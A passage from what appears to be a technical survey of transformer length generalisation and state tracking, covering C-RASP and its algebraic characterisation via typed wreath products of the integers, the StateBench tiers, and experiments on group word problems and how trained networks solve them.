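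*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account of length generalisation available, but notes that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length for the training strings for C-RASP in general. For a finite-precision fragment of C-RASP, the known bounds on this length are exponential, although in experiments transformers often generalise after training on quite short strings.

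### Why the Krohn–Rhodes pieces do not fit

C-RASP cannot express a reset or any nontrivial finite group. Both facts follow from a simple condition on counters.

Suppose a counter adds a fixed integer $E(\sigma)$ for each symbol $\sigma$. If some string takes an automaton from a state back to that state but changes the counter, repeating the string drives the counter past every constant in the program. From then on, the program's comparisons give the same result whichever state the automaton is in. A counter can therefore help the program track the automaton only if it returns to the same value whenever the automaton returns to the same state. This means that every state $q$ has a value $V(q)$ with

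$$V(q\cdot\sigma) = V(q) + E(\sigma)$$

for every transition between states that can reach each other. The counter distinguishes two states if their values differ.

In a flip-flop, "set to 0" leaves state 0 unchanged, so its $E$ must be 0. Likewise, "set to 1" leaves state 1 unchanged, so its $E$ is also 0. No input then changes the counter, so both states have the same value. In a permutation automaton, repeating any symbol $\sigma$ some number $n$ of times returns every state to itself, so $nE(\sigma) = 0$ and therefore $E(\sigma) = 0$.

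The running example, "the number of a's after the last b is even", fails for both reasons. Reading two a's returns the automaton to the state it started in, so $E(a) = 0$. Reading a b leaves the state "even" unchanged, so $E(b) = 0$. For $(ab)^*$, however, the only condition is $E(a) + E(b) = 0$, and setting $E(a) = 1$ and $E(b) = -1$ gives the count $h$ in the program above.

The Krohn–Rhodes theorem builds every finite automaton from resets and finite groups, but this decomposition may not show whether a transformer can extend a language to longer inputs. Even if a language can be recognized by a cascade of resets, a transformer may not extend any of those resets to longer inputs. The basic unit of C-RASP is a counter over all the integers, which form an infinite group and so lie outside the theorem.

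### Building with the integers

The ordinary wreath product of just two copies of the integers $\mathbb{Z}$ is too powerful to use instead. Level 1 can count the symbols read so far, and level 2 can add $2^t$ when it reads a 1 after $t$ earlier symbols. After the string 1011, level 1 holds 4 and level 2 holds $1 + 4 + 8 = 13$. Each string gives a different pair of numbers, so if any set of pairs can be the accepting set, this cascade recognises every language over 0 and 1, including ones that no computer program can decide.

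*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* avoids this with typed monoids, which Andreas Krebs developed in 2008. A typed monoid has a finite list of permitted accepting sets, called types, and a finite list of elements that input symbols can represent. For the integers, the basic types are "at least 1" and "at most 0", and the permitted elements are 1 and −1. If a represents 1 and b represents −1, the type "at least 1" recognises the strings with more a's than b's.

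In a typed wreath product, level 2 can use level 1's count only through finitely many comparisons with constants. For example, it can check whether the count is above 5, but it cannot add $2^t$ for every $t$.

With this restriction, the paper proves that a language is in C-RASP if and only if its syntactic monoid belongs to the class generated by iterated typed wreath products of $\mathbb{Z}$. The result also covers non-regular languages. Programs with counts nested $k$ deep correspond to $2k$ copies of $\mathbb{Z}$, because each level uses a second copy for its constants.

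### Dividing out one counter at a time

For a regular language, we now have to decide whether a finite monoid divides some wreath product of copies of the integers. The number of copies has no obvious limit, and there are infinitely many ways to map the monoid to $\mathbb{Z}$. The paper's procedure chooses one map, finds what information it loses, and repeats this on what remains.

In the six-element syntactic monoid of $(ab)^*$, the first map assigns height 1 to $a$, −1 to $b$, and 0 to $1$, $ab$ and $ba$. It assigns every integer to the element $0$, which stands for strings with an error, because such a string can have any height. Height therefore distinguishes $a$ from $b$, but it doesn't distinguish $1$, $ab$ and $ba$ from one another or show whether an error has occurred. Further maps recover this information, and according to the paper, three copies of $\mathbb{Z}$ are enough.

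For groups, the lost information is the normal subgroup of elements that map to the identity. Elements of a monoid may lack inverses, so the lost information can differ from one height to the next. The procedure records it in Bret Tilson's derived category (1987), which has one object for each height. The arrows from each object are the changes that monoid elements can make from that height. The decomposition is complete when the maps distinguish all arrows with the same start and end.

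An equivalent version works on the minimal automaton and is easier to do by hand:

1. Take a set of states that can all reach each other, as large as possible.
2. Find all integer weights that satisfy the condition $V(q\cdot\sigma) = V(q) + E(\sigma)$ inside the set.
3. Treat a symbol read at one value of $V$ as different from the same symbol read at another value, and look for weights again.
4. Stop when a round distinguishes no new states.

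The language is in C-RASP if, in each such set, the counters distinguish all the states from each other and from the states just outside the set.

For $(ab)^*$, the first round is enough. The two states that can reach each other have heights 0 and 1. The automaton enters the error state only by reading b at height 0, which gives −1, or a at height 1, which gives 2. Both values differ from 0 and 1, so a program can detect the error. The result is the program given earlier.

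The conditions on the weights are linear equations, and each round before the last distinguishes at least one new pair of states, so the procedure takes polynomial time in the number of states. Testing whether the same automaton's language is star-free is PSPACE-complete, so membership in the smaller class is much easier to test.

The paper proves that if the procedure fails, no C-RASP program recognizes the language. The proof takes two states that no permitted counter distinguishes and puts a very long loop at the start of the string, which pushes all the other counters far beyond the program's constants. The program then treats the two states alike, even though some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other.

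### Two similar languages

The languages $(ab+bbaa)^*$ and $(ab+aabb)^*$ both consist of blocks of two and four letters with equal numbers of a's and b's. Both are star-free and neither is R-trivial, but only the first is in C-RASP.

In both languages, the first round gives $E(a) = 1$ and $E(b) = -1$. For $(ab+bbaa)^*$ the states correspond to the part of the current block read so far:

| Read so far in the block | nothing | a | b | bb | bba |
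|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Second counter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The strings b and bba end at the same height, but a second counter can distinguish them. It adds 1 for each a read at height −2 and subtracts 1 for each a read at height −1. It returns to 0 at the end of every block, as required. It can also be used to detect errors that cannot be detected from the height alone. For example, the string ba ends at height 0, but its second counter is −1, which never happens in a correct string.

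For $(ab+aabb)^*$ the states are:

| Read so far in the block | nothing | a | aa | aab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Here a and aab have the same height, and in both states a b completes the block. A further counter has to treat both b's alike, because the program sees the same symbol at the same height. If it adds $x$ for such a b, then

$$V(\text{nothing}) = V(\text{a}) + x = V(\text{aab}) + x,$$

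so a and aab get the same value. No later round can separate them, and the language is not in C-RASP.

This language contains a flip-flop. From either state a or state aab, the string ba leads to state a and the string baab leads to state aab. If the input is an a followed by any sequence of these two strings, the automaton's final state therefore depends only on the last string. A model has to remember which string came last, because abb can follow state a but not state aab.

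The paper derives a quicker test from this. An aperiodic monoid cannot be in C-RASP if it has two different elements $e$ and $f$ with $e^2 = e$, $f^2 = f$ and $eM = fM$. Such elements satisfy $ef = f$ and $fe = e$, so together with the identity they form a copy of $U_2$. A language can pass this test and still not be in C-RASP. The language $(ab+bba)^*$ contains no such copy, but its two blocks require $E(a) + E(b) = 0$ and $E(a) + 2E(b) = 0$, so both weights must be 0 and no counter works.

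### What remains of the Krohn–Rhodes method

The syntactic monoid, division and the wreath product remain useful for C-RASP, with new building blocks that come from bracket languages. Let $\mathcal{D}_1 = (ab)^*$ and $\mathcal{D}_{k+1} = (a\,\mathcal{D}_k\,b)^*$, so that $\mathcal{D}_k$ contains the correctly nested brackets of depth at most $k$, with $a$ as the opening bracket. The paper proves that a regular language is in C-RASP exactly when wreath products of the syntactic monoids of these languages can simulate its own syntactic monoid. Each building block is a counter with a limited range that permanently records an error if the count leaves the range.

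These bounded counters also show that one Krohn–Rhodes decomposition is not enough to predict generalisation, because a reset in one cascade does not mean that the language itself requires a reset. Our cascade for $(ab)^*$ had two resets, which suggests that transformers should have difficulty with this language. Another cascade for the same monoid has a counter modulo 4 (modulo $k+3$ for $\mathcal{D}_k$) and write-once bits that record whether the height has left its range. The modular counter is a group, which C-RASP cannot express either. But as long as the height stays in range, an ordinary counter gives the same information, and C-RASP can express that.

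The Krohn–Rhodes theorem also guarantees that every finite monoid can be decomposed into the theorem's building blocks, but a decomposition into bounded counters is not guaranteed. The theory's predictions come from the procedure's failure on some monoids.

### Testing the prediction

The paper tested the theory with small GPT-2 transformers without position encodings. Each model had to predict the automaton's state at a separator placed after every symbol of a string. Like the end marker discussed earlier, the separator kept the model from simply reading off the last symbol. The last symbol is enough to recognize the strings that end in b, but not if a third symbol e can follow the b without changing the state, even though both languages have the same syntactic monoid.

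For the two similar languages, training strings had up to 50 symbols and test strings up to 150. The transformers extended $(ab+bbaa)^*$ to the longer strings but not $(ab+aabb)^*$. The main experiment used 125 languages, with the same training lengths and tests up to 500 symbols. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for the languages in C-RASP and fell quickly beyond the training lengths for the rest. These languages from the test set show where other classes make the wrong prediction:

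| Language | Smallest class containing it | In C-RASP | Extended to longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some a has a b later in the string | R-trivial | Yes | Yes |
| $(ab)^*$ | Aperiodic | Yes | Yes |
| $(ab+bbaa)^*$ | Aperiodic | Yes | Yes |
| $(ab+bba)^*$ | Aperiodic | No | No |
| $(ab+aabb)^*$ | Aperiodic | No | No |
| The number of b's is even | Solvable | No | No |

Transformers extend the second and third languages to longer inputs, although neither is R-trivial, and fail to extend the fourth and fifth, although both are star-free. Circuit classes are even less useful for predicting which languages transformers extend, since TC0 contains all six.

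For each language, the experimenters tried many model sizes and learning rates. Among the settings that gave perfect accuracy at the training lengths, they kept the one with the best accuracy on the longest test strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random initialisations until five models were perfect at the training lengths, and their main results are for the best of these five. This gives every language a good chance of success, so the failures outside C-RASP are strong evidence. The successes are weaker evidence about a typical training run, although averages over the five models show the same division between languages inside and outside C-RASP. The pattern also held with ten times as much training data, and for a second set of 50 more complex languages with training strings of up to 200 symbols.

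Transformers have done worse in other experiments. Li and Cotterell found that they failed to generalise on languages that are not R-trivial. However, only three of the non-R-trivial languages tested were in C-RASP, and the models had to classify whole strings instead of predicting states. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, described in the first section, used much longer tests, and transformers eventually failed even on an R-trivial task.

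The procedure also assumes that the transformer has no position encodings. According to *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, C-RASP can express $(aa)^*$ if programs can also use the remainders of positions and refer to nearby positions. Some simple patterns also require references to nearby positions. Over the alphabet a and b, the strings that contain ab form an R-trivial language, but the language of strings that contain bb is outside ordinary C-RASP. Detecting bb requires knowing whether the previous symbol was b, and each new symbol overwrites that information. Nobody has found a procedure that decides which regular languages the extended version of C-RASP contains.

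## Testing trained models against the predicted class

If an architecture cannot express a language, every model with that architecture fails on it once the strings are long enough. But a model's failure does not show that the architecture is too weak, because training may have failed to find a solution that exists. To test whether a language's class matters, we need tasks that differ in class but are otherwise as similar as possible.

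### Designing the test

The $S_5$ word problem has 120 states and parity has two, so comparing a model's results on them does not isolate the effect of the predicted class. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, which instead derives four tasks, or tiers, from one source sequence of variable assignments. Some steps in the source assign a new constant, and others swap two variables through a temporary one. The easier tiers change what the assignments do but keep their number and positions.

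Suppose a starts at 4 and b at 7, and a swap contains the line "a ← b". The four tiers then have these lines:

| Tier | Line | Value of a afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| General | a ← b | 7 |
| Solvable | a ← a + 3 | 7 |
| Aperiodic | a ← 7 | 7 |
| R-trivial | a ← 4 | 4 |

The first three versions end in the same state, so they differ only in how a model can find that state. In the R-trivial version, every variable keeps its initial value, so a model can succeed by ignoring later assignments. Many other R-trivial languages are harder.

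The general tier also includes easier tasks that involve only solvable groups. Its sequences have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, plus a temporary one. Copying a value into a variable always erases the old value, so with four variables and a temporary one, at most four independent values survive a copy. The largest group that can arise is therefore $S_4$, which is solvable. Only the sequences with 8 or 16 variables require a non-solvable group, so a score that combines all four sizes mixes the two classes.

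StateBench presents each sequence in six formats, including code, spreadsheet instructions and a story about people moving between rooms. This helps distinguish a failure to track state from a failure to understand the wording.

A test also needs an explicit chance level. StateBench offers five possible final states for each sequence, so guessing gives 20 percent. If the model must write the final state itself, the chance level is lower and depends on the task. For example, a fixed number of random swaps of five objects can produce only half of the 120 arrangements, because the number of swaps determines whether the permutation is even or odd. Chance is therefore about 1/60 instead of 1/120.

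Test results also depend on the scoring rule and on which training runs are reported. A model that is right at each position with probability 0.99, independently, gets about 37 percent of 100-symbol strings entirely right. The best of many training runs shows whether training can find a solution, while the median shows what training usually finds.

#### Held-out pairs of inputs

A model might do well by memorising the effects of short patterns. Lee (2026), in *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking*, tests for this by excluding certain pairs of consecutive inputs from training and putting them in every test sequence. These pairs would be missing from a memorised table, but a model doesn't need such a table if it has learned how each single input changes each state.

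The task uses $S_3 \times S_3$, which is two independent copies of $S_3$ and has 36 elements. Lee's model, trained on sequences of 8 inputs, got all 250 test sequences right at every length tested, up to 1,048,576. The baselines were a recurrent network, an SSM and a model that ignores input order, and all three stayed near chance (1/36). The results were similar whether the two held-out inputs acted on the same copy of $S_3$ or on different ones.

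However, this does not show that the held-out pairs caused the baselines to fail. They trained on only 200 sequences, and in a separate test with 1,000 sequences they were also at chance on an order-dependent task with just six possible answers. A better control would train the same baselines with every pair present and check that they learn the task. Lee's model also received training signals about individual inputs that the baselines did not, and the paper does not disclose how its hidden state works. Finally, $S_3 \times S_3$ is solvable, so the main result does not test the general class. (Lee describes the word problem of every non-commutative group as complete for NC1, but the theorem requires a non-solvable group.)

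### How many layers transformers needed

Alongside their constructions, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on 19 semiautomata. The models read sequences of 100 random inputs and predicted the state after each input. The table's figures show per-position accuracy on new strings and come from 20 training runs for each task at each depth from 1 to 16 layers.

| Task | Class | States | Fewest layers for 99% in the best run | Median accuracy with 16 layers |
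|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bracket types, depth at most 4 | Aperiodic | 31 | 1 | 100 |
| Elevator with 9 floors | Aperiodic | 9 | 2 | 100 |
| $\mathbb{Z}_2 \times \mathbb{Z}_2$ | Solvable | 4 | 3 | 59.3 |
| Symmetries of a square | Solvable | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Quaternion group | Solvable | 8 | 6 | 99.4 |
| $A_4$ | Solvable | 12 | 10 | 98.5 |
| $S_4$ | Solvable | 24 | 13 | 97.8 |
| $A_5$ | Not solvable | 60 | 7 | 100 |
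| $S_5$ | Not solvable | 120 | 13 | 99.1 |

Some of these results match what the algebra predicts. Tasks without groups needed the fewest layers. The two groups with eight elements are a good comparison because they are the same size. The symmetry group of a square splits into a rotation part and a reflection part, while the quaternion group doesn't split this way and needs a larger construction. In training, the quaternion group also needed twice as many layers as the symmetry group of the square.

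Other results do not fit the prediction. $A_4$ is a solvable subgroup of $A_5$, but it needed more layers than $A_5$, and $S_4$ needed as many as $S_5$. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger groups may be easier to learn in one respect, because each state label carries more information. The number of layers a group needs also does not predict how reliably training works. With 16 layers, the median run was much worse on $\mathbb{Z}_2 \times \mathbb{Z}_2$ than on $S_5$, although the best run on each was nearly perfect.

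#### How the learned solutions broke

The same transformers did worse when the test strings came from a different distribution. For parity, Liu and colleagues trained on strings of 40 symbols in which 0 and 1 were equally likely, then varied the probability of a 1 from 0.05 to 0.95. Accuracy fell as this probability moved away from one half. It was lowest for strings with a number of 1s that was rare in training, as one would expect if the model counts the 1s and looks up the parity of that number.

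Low counts caused more errors than high ones. In training, a low count usually occurs near the start of a string, so the model may have learned to associate counts with positions. Randomly shifting the positions during training greatly improved accuracy on low counts. It also helped on strings of up to 128 symbols, but the model remained unreliable on them. An LSTM made no errors in any of these tests.

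Transformers could also handle the longer strings if they wrote out the state after each input and had an attention bias towards recent positions. Writing out the states without this bias did not improve length generalisation, because the model could compute the answer from the original inputs instead of the written states.

Models also differ in how many state labels they need during training. When Liu and colleagues hid some of the labels for $S_5$, the transformers got worse but the LSTM did not. Siems and colleagues found a similar problem when they fine-tuned the transformer Qwen3-0.6B on Python sessions that permute five variables. Accuracy fell as print statements became rarer, and the model never learned the task when each command encoded an arbitrary permutation instead of a swap. Comparisons between architectures should therefore use the same number of state labels.

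### StateBench with models trained on the task

For StateBench, the experimenters trained 275-million-parameter models from random initialisation on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. The hybrids in the table combine Gated DeltaNet layers with attention layers that have no position encodings.

| Model | R-trivial and aperiodic | Solvable | General |
|---|---|---|---|
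| Transformer, no position encodings | Declines just beyond 256 | Does not generalise to longer sequences | Not fully learned even at training lengths |
| Transformer, rotary encodings | Declines after about ten times the training length | Does not generalise to longer sequences | Not fully learned even at training lengths |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues from 0 to 1 | Perfect | Perfect | Declines just beyond 256 |
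| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | Perfect | Perfect | Declines after about ten times the training length |
| Hybrid, eigenvalues from 0 to 1 | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Generalises less far than the other hybrid |
| Hybrid, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Generalises further than the other hybrid |

Negative eigenvalues helped on the general tier, as the theory predicts, because they let a layer swap values by reflection. But three results need further explanation.

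Transformers did not generalise fully even on the R-trivial tier, although a fixed-precision attention head can detect whether a symbol has occurred. As in the flip-flop experiments, a solution that works at every length existed, but training did not find one.

The success of non-negative Gated DeltaNet on the solvable tier is more surprising, because these models cannot count modulo 2 in exact arithmetic. The paper attributes the success to rounding, which can produce a counter, as in the construction for $(aa)^*$, but there is no evidence that the trained models use anything similar.

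The way StateBench builds the tier suggests another explanation. The variables only take values that also occur in the source sequence. A change from 7 back to 4 can appear in the sequence as either a decrease of 3 or an increase of $N - 3$ modulo $N$. With decreases, a running total never leaves the range from 0 to $N - 1$, so the model needs only a bounded counter, which is aperiodic and which non-negative Gated DeltaNet can express without relying on rounding. A test with only positive increments and a total that wraps around many times would distinguish the two explanations.

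Frequent overwriting cannot be the whole explanation. Each source sequence has 1 to 64 assignments of a new constant, which limit how far back a model has to track some values, but the longest chain of dependent assignments in the solvable tier has about 21,300 steps, far more than any training sequence has.

The third puzzle is that Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can express every regular language but still declined on long sequences in the general tier. One possible cause is accumulated error. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* studies recurrent models on groups and finds that they stay accurate only while the spread of hidden vectors for the same state is small relative to the distance between different states. The point where this stops holding predicts the sequence length at which accuracy collapses. A model can therefore learn approximately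 the right update and still fail because it does not correct small errors.

### Pretrained models

The StateBench paper also tested models that had not been trained on the benchmark. These included the 7-billion-parameter transformer Olmo-3, a similar model called Olmo-3-Hybrid that combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, and several smaller models trained on the same data. The main results use each model's best score among the six formats.

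Almost all of the models did well on the R-trivial tier. On the aperiodic tier, the 7B models reached only about 90 percent and got worse on longer sequences. On the general tier, every model performed at chance regardless of sequence length. The hybrids can express this tier in theory, so their failure must come from what they learned.

Accuracy depended heavily on the format. Small models were nearly perfect on R-trivial sequences written as special numbers hidden in ordinary text, but near chance on the same sequences written as spreadsheet instructions. Scoring each model on its best format is a reasonable way to measure what it can do, but it overstates how well the model would do on a format chosen at random.

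The paper concludes that Krohn–Rhodes complexity, length and model size affect accuracy most. Here "Krohn–Rhodes complexity" means the four tiers, not the number of group levels in a cascade.

#### Frontier models

The paper also tested four models released in September 2026, which had to write the final state themselves: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on the R-trivial and aperiodic tiers. On the solvable and general tiers, their accuracy fell to what the paper calls chance once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The paper gives no chance level for written answers, and its introduction describes the results on the hardest problems as near zero.

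The paper calls these models "reasoning LLMs" but does not report how much reasoning they could do or whether they could run code. A transformer that writes out the state after every update can express all four tiers, and a model that could run code would only need to copy the assignments into a program. The scores therefore do not measure what the models can express in a single pass.

Small errors in long reasoning could produce the same pattern. The longest prompts in the general tier have about 15 tokens per assignment, so 10,000 to 64,000 tokens correspond to roughly 700 to 4,400 assignments. A model that writes out every update, makes a mistake in one of every 1,000, and never corrects its mistakes would be right about half the time after 700 updates and about 1 percent of the time after 4,400. In the aperiodic tier, the model only has to find the last value written to each variable,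 so errors do not accumulate. Results at several reasoning budgets, with tools disabled, would help distinguish this explanation from a limit on the architecture.

### Sensitivity

The StateBench paper attributes the greater difficulty of the upper two tiers to sensitivity, which measures how often changing one step of the input changes the final answer. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity because flipping any bit of a string changes its parity. When a variable is repeatedly overwritten, however, only its last value matters. With four variables and 49 assignments, for example, only 4 steps (about 8 percent) affect the final state.

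| Tier | Median sensitivity | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | 0.08 | 0.00–0.91 |
| Aperiodic | 0.08 | 0.00–0.91 |
| Solvable | 0.76 | 0.06–1.00 |
| General | 0.75 | 0.04–1.00 |

Within the general tier, models also did worse on sequences with higher sensitivity, which agrees with Hahn and Rofin's (2024) finding that transformers have difficulty learning sensitive functions. However, sensitivity does not explain the difference between the upper two tiers. Their median sensitivities are almost equal, but Gated DeltaNet generalised perfectly on only one of them. Training on low-sensitivity sequences first made almost no difference, except that transformers with rotary encodings improved slightly at the training lengths.

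The paper states that a word problem is highly sensitive if and only if its monoid is not aperiodic. Whether this is true depends on which strings we average over. Suppose the running example, "the number of a's after the last b is even", also has a symbol c that leaves the state unchanged. The monoid contains $\mathbb{Z}_2$, but nothing before the last b affects the answer. If the three symbols are equally likely, only about three positions affect the answer on average, however long the string is. If b is very rare, almost every position can affect it.

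#### Comparison with real code

The paper measured sensitivity in CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions with given inputs and outputs, to see which tiers resemble real programs. It followed each program's execution path and unrolled the loops. Many programs had either very high or very low sensitivity, and fewer were in between. The paper concludes that non-aperiodic state tracking matters for understanding code.

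High sensitivity is only indirect evidence that real code needs counters or permutations. A program that adds 50 items to a list is highly sensitive, since changing any item changes the output, but it does not count modulo anything. Its output also grows with the input, so it falls outside the theory of finite monoids. Direct evidence would require identifying the updates themselves and the groups they generate.

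### Do trained networks contain the cascade?

Accuracy does not show how a network gets its answers. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined the internal workings of transformers trained to compute products in $S_3$ and $S_5$. In most experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model, on sequences of 100 permutations.

Two counters in a cascade are enough for $S_3$, so a constant number of layers would do. No constant-depth method that works at every length is known for $S_5$. The doubling method described earlier works for both groups.

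Li and colleagues distinguished these algorithms by copying internal activations from one run into another. They took two sequences that differ only in the first permutation and ran the model on both. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activations for the first few positions of one run with those of the other, then checked whether the answer changed to match. With eight permutations $a_1$ to $a_8$, the doubling method gives:

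| Layers completed | Product stored at the last position | Positions to replace to change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a_8$ | 1 |
| 1 | $a_7a_8$ | 1–2 |
| 2 | $a_5a_6a_7a_8$ | 1–4 |
| 3 | $a_1a_2\cdots a_8$ | 1–8 |

The number of positions doubles with each layer. A constant-depth algorithm would instead bring the information to the last position in the same number of layers for any sequence length.

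The trained models fell into two groups. Some matched the doubling method. Others first computed the product's parity (whether it was an even or odd permutation), then found the rest of the answer by a process that also resembled doubling. Simple classifiers trained on the activations gave the same division. In the models that computed parity first, the classifiers could recover it from early layers, where some attention heads focused on the odd permutations. In the other models, they could recover it only at the last layer or not at all.

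The models that compute parity first contain part of the predicted cascade. In the cascades for both $S_3$ and $S_5$, level 1 is a counter modulo 2 that stores parity. For $S_3$, the models' final representations form a triangular prism, with parity separated along one direction and three clusters in the others. This matches the form of the cascade's state, which is a bit and one of three values. But Li and colleagues found no evidence of a constant-depth algorithm for the whole of $S_3$, so the models don't seem to compute the three-valued part with a counter modulo 3. They also caution that a network using an algorithm must match its predicted patterns, but that matching them does not prove the network uses it.

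If transformers trained from scratch also tend to use doubling, this could explain why $S_4$ needed as many layers as $S_5$ in the earlier experiments. At length 100, doubling takes seven layers for any group, solvable or not.

Which algorithm a model learned depended partly on chance. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, and changing only the order of the training data could change which one a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models usually learned the doubling method, while those trained from scratch usually computed parity first. Training on parity before the main task also led models to compute parity first. Models that used doubling alone tended to generalise better, but accuracy in both groups dropped sharply not far beyond the training length. In the models that computed parity first, parity stayed accurate for longer than the full state.

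*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggests that a trained model may not use the same algorithm for all sequence lengths. In its experiments on $S_5$, transformers learned largely separate solutions for different lengths, and Mamba did so to a lesser extent. Analysing a model at one length may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves at another.

Researchers disagree about what networks learn even for products of two group elements. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) describes two interpretations from 2023. In one, the network represents group elements as matrices and multiplies them. In the other, it works with quotient groups, which is closer to a cascade because the first level of a group's cascade can track a quotient.

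The clearest match between theory and a trained network is the single head, described earlier, that performs the reflections in the DeltaNet model of Siems and colleagues. Its keys also occupied far fewer dimensions than those of any other head. This fits the theoretical construction, in which every key is a difference between two of the five coordinates, so the keys together span only four dimensions.
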